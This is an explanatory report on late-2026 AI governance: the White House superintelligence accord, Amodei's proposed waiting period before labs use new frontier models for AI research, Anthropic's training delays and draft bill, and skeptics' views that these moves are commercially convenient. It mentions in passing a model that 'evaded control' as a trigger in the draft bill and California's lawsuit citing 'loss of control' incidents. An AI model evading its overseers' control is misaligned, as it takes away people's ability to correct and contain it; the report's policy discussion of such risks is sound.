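Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Gan describes it as a voluntary commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, and Gan estimates that it would not slow the race.

A signatory could pass an audit and release its model the next day. The accord may still have some indirect effect, because if a lab ignored an auditor's written warning, victims could use the warning as evidence of negligence. OpenAI described the access it gave four outside evaluators in November as partly a way to meet its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

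### Amodei's waiting period

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The proposal targets internal use. If a lab produced a new frontier model every six months, the 90-day wait could lengthen each cycle by a third to a half, though the lab could continue research with its older models. It could also use the time to run audits with existing interpretability tools, but 90 days is far too short to develop the reliable "MRI for AI" that Amodei expected to take 5 to 10 years.

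Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal.

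Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. In the passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits, but he would keep the negligence standard rather than adopt strict liability.

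thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that the required reports and tests would have any force, since a company that wanted to could write a risk report that looked adequate.

The draft bill Anthropic had shown members of Congress in October was narrower. It would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In June the department had acted against Anthropic by letter.

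### Incentives, government pressure or convenience

Some of these delays suggest that labs already have reasons to be careful. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months before the export-control order, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under its own policy. Both companies were planning to go public, so a major cyberattack involving one of their models could have cost their owners a lot of money. The danger was also easy to demonstrate, and the harm might have come within months.

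The government directly caused the June withdrawal and the limited release of GPT-5.6. It may also have influenced decisions that look voluntary. OpenAI announced within a day of the White House accord that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a wider push in the industry to slow down at the time. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a "loss of control". Such a lawsuit raises the company's cost share even if it concerns past incidents.

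Skeptics see these moves as commercially convenient. Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for a global pause in June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the training delay did not affect what it was selling at the time.

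According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on November 30, the day Amodei published the essay announcing the six-week delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may not explain the rise, but investors do not seem to have treated the delay as a serious loss. Outsiders cannot verify the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original start date and it decides when its security is good enough.

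Convenience is a weaker explanation for the four-month delay of Mythos, which gave up part of a valuable lead, though the estimate of that loss comes from Amodei. Anthropic has said it will extend its current training delay if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January. An extension would be better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks, because each additional month would give competitors more time to get ahead.
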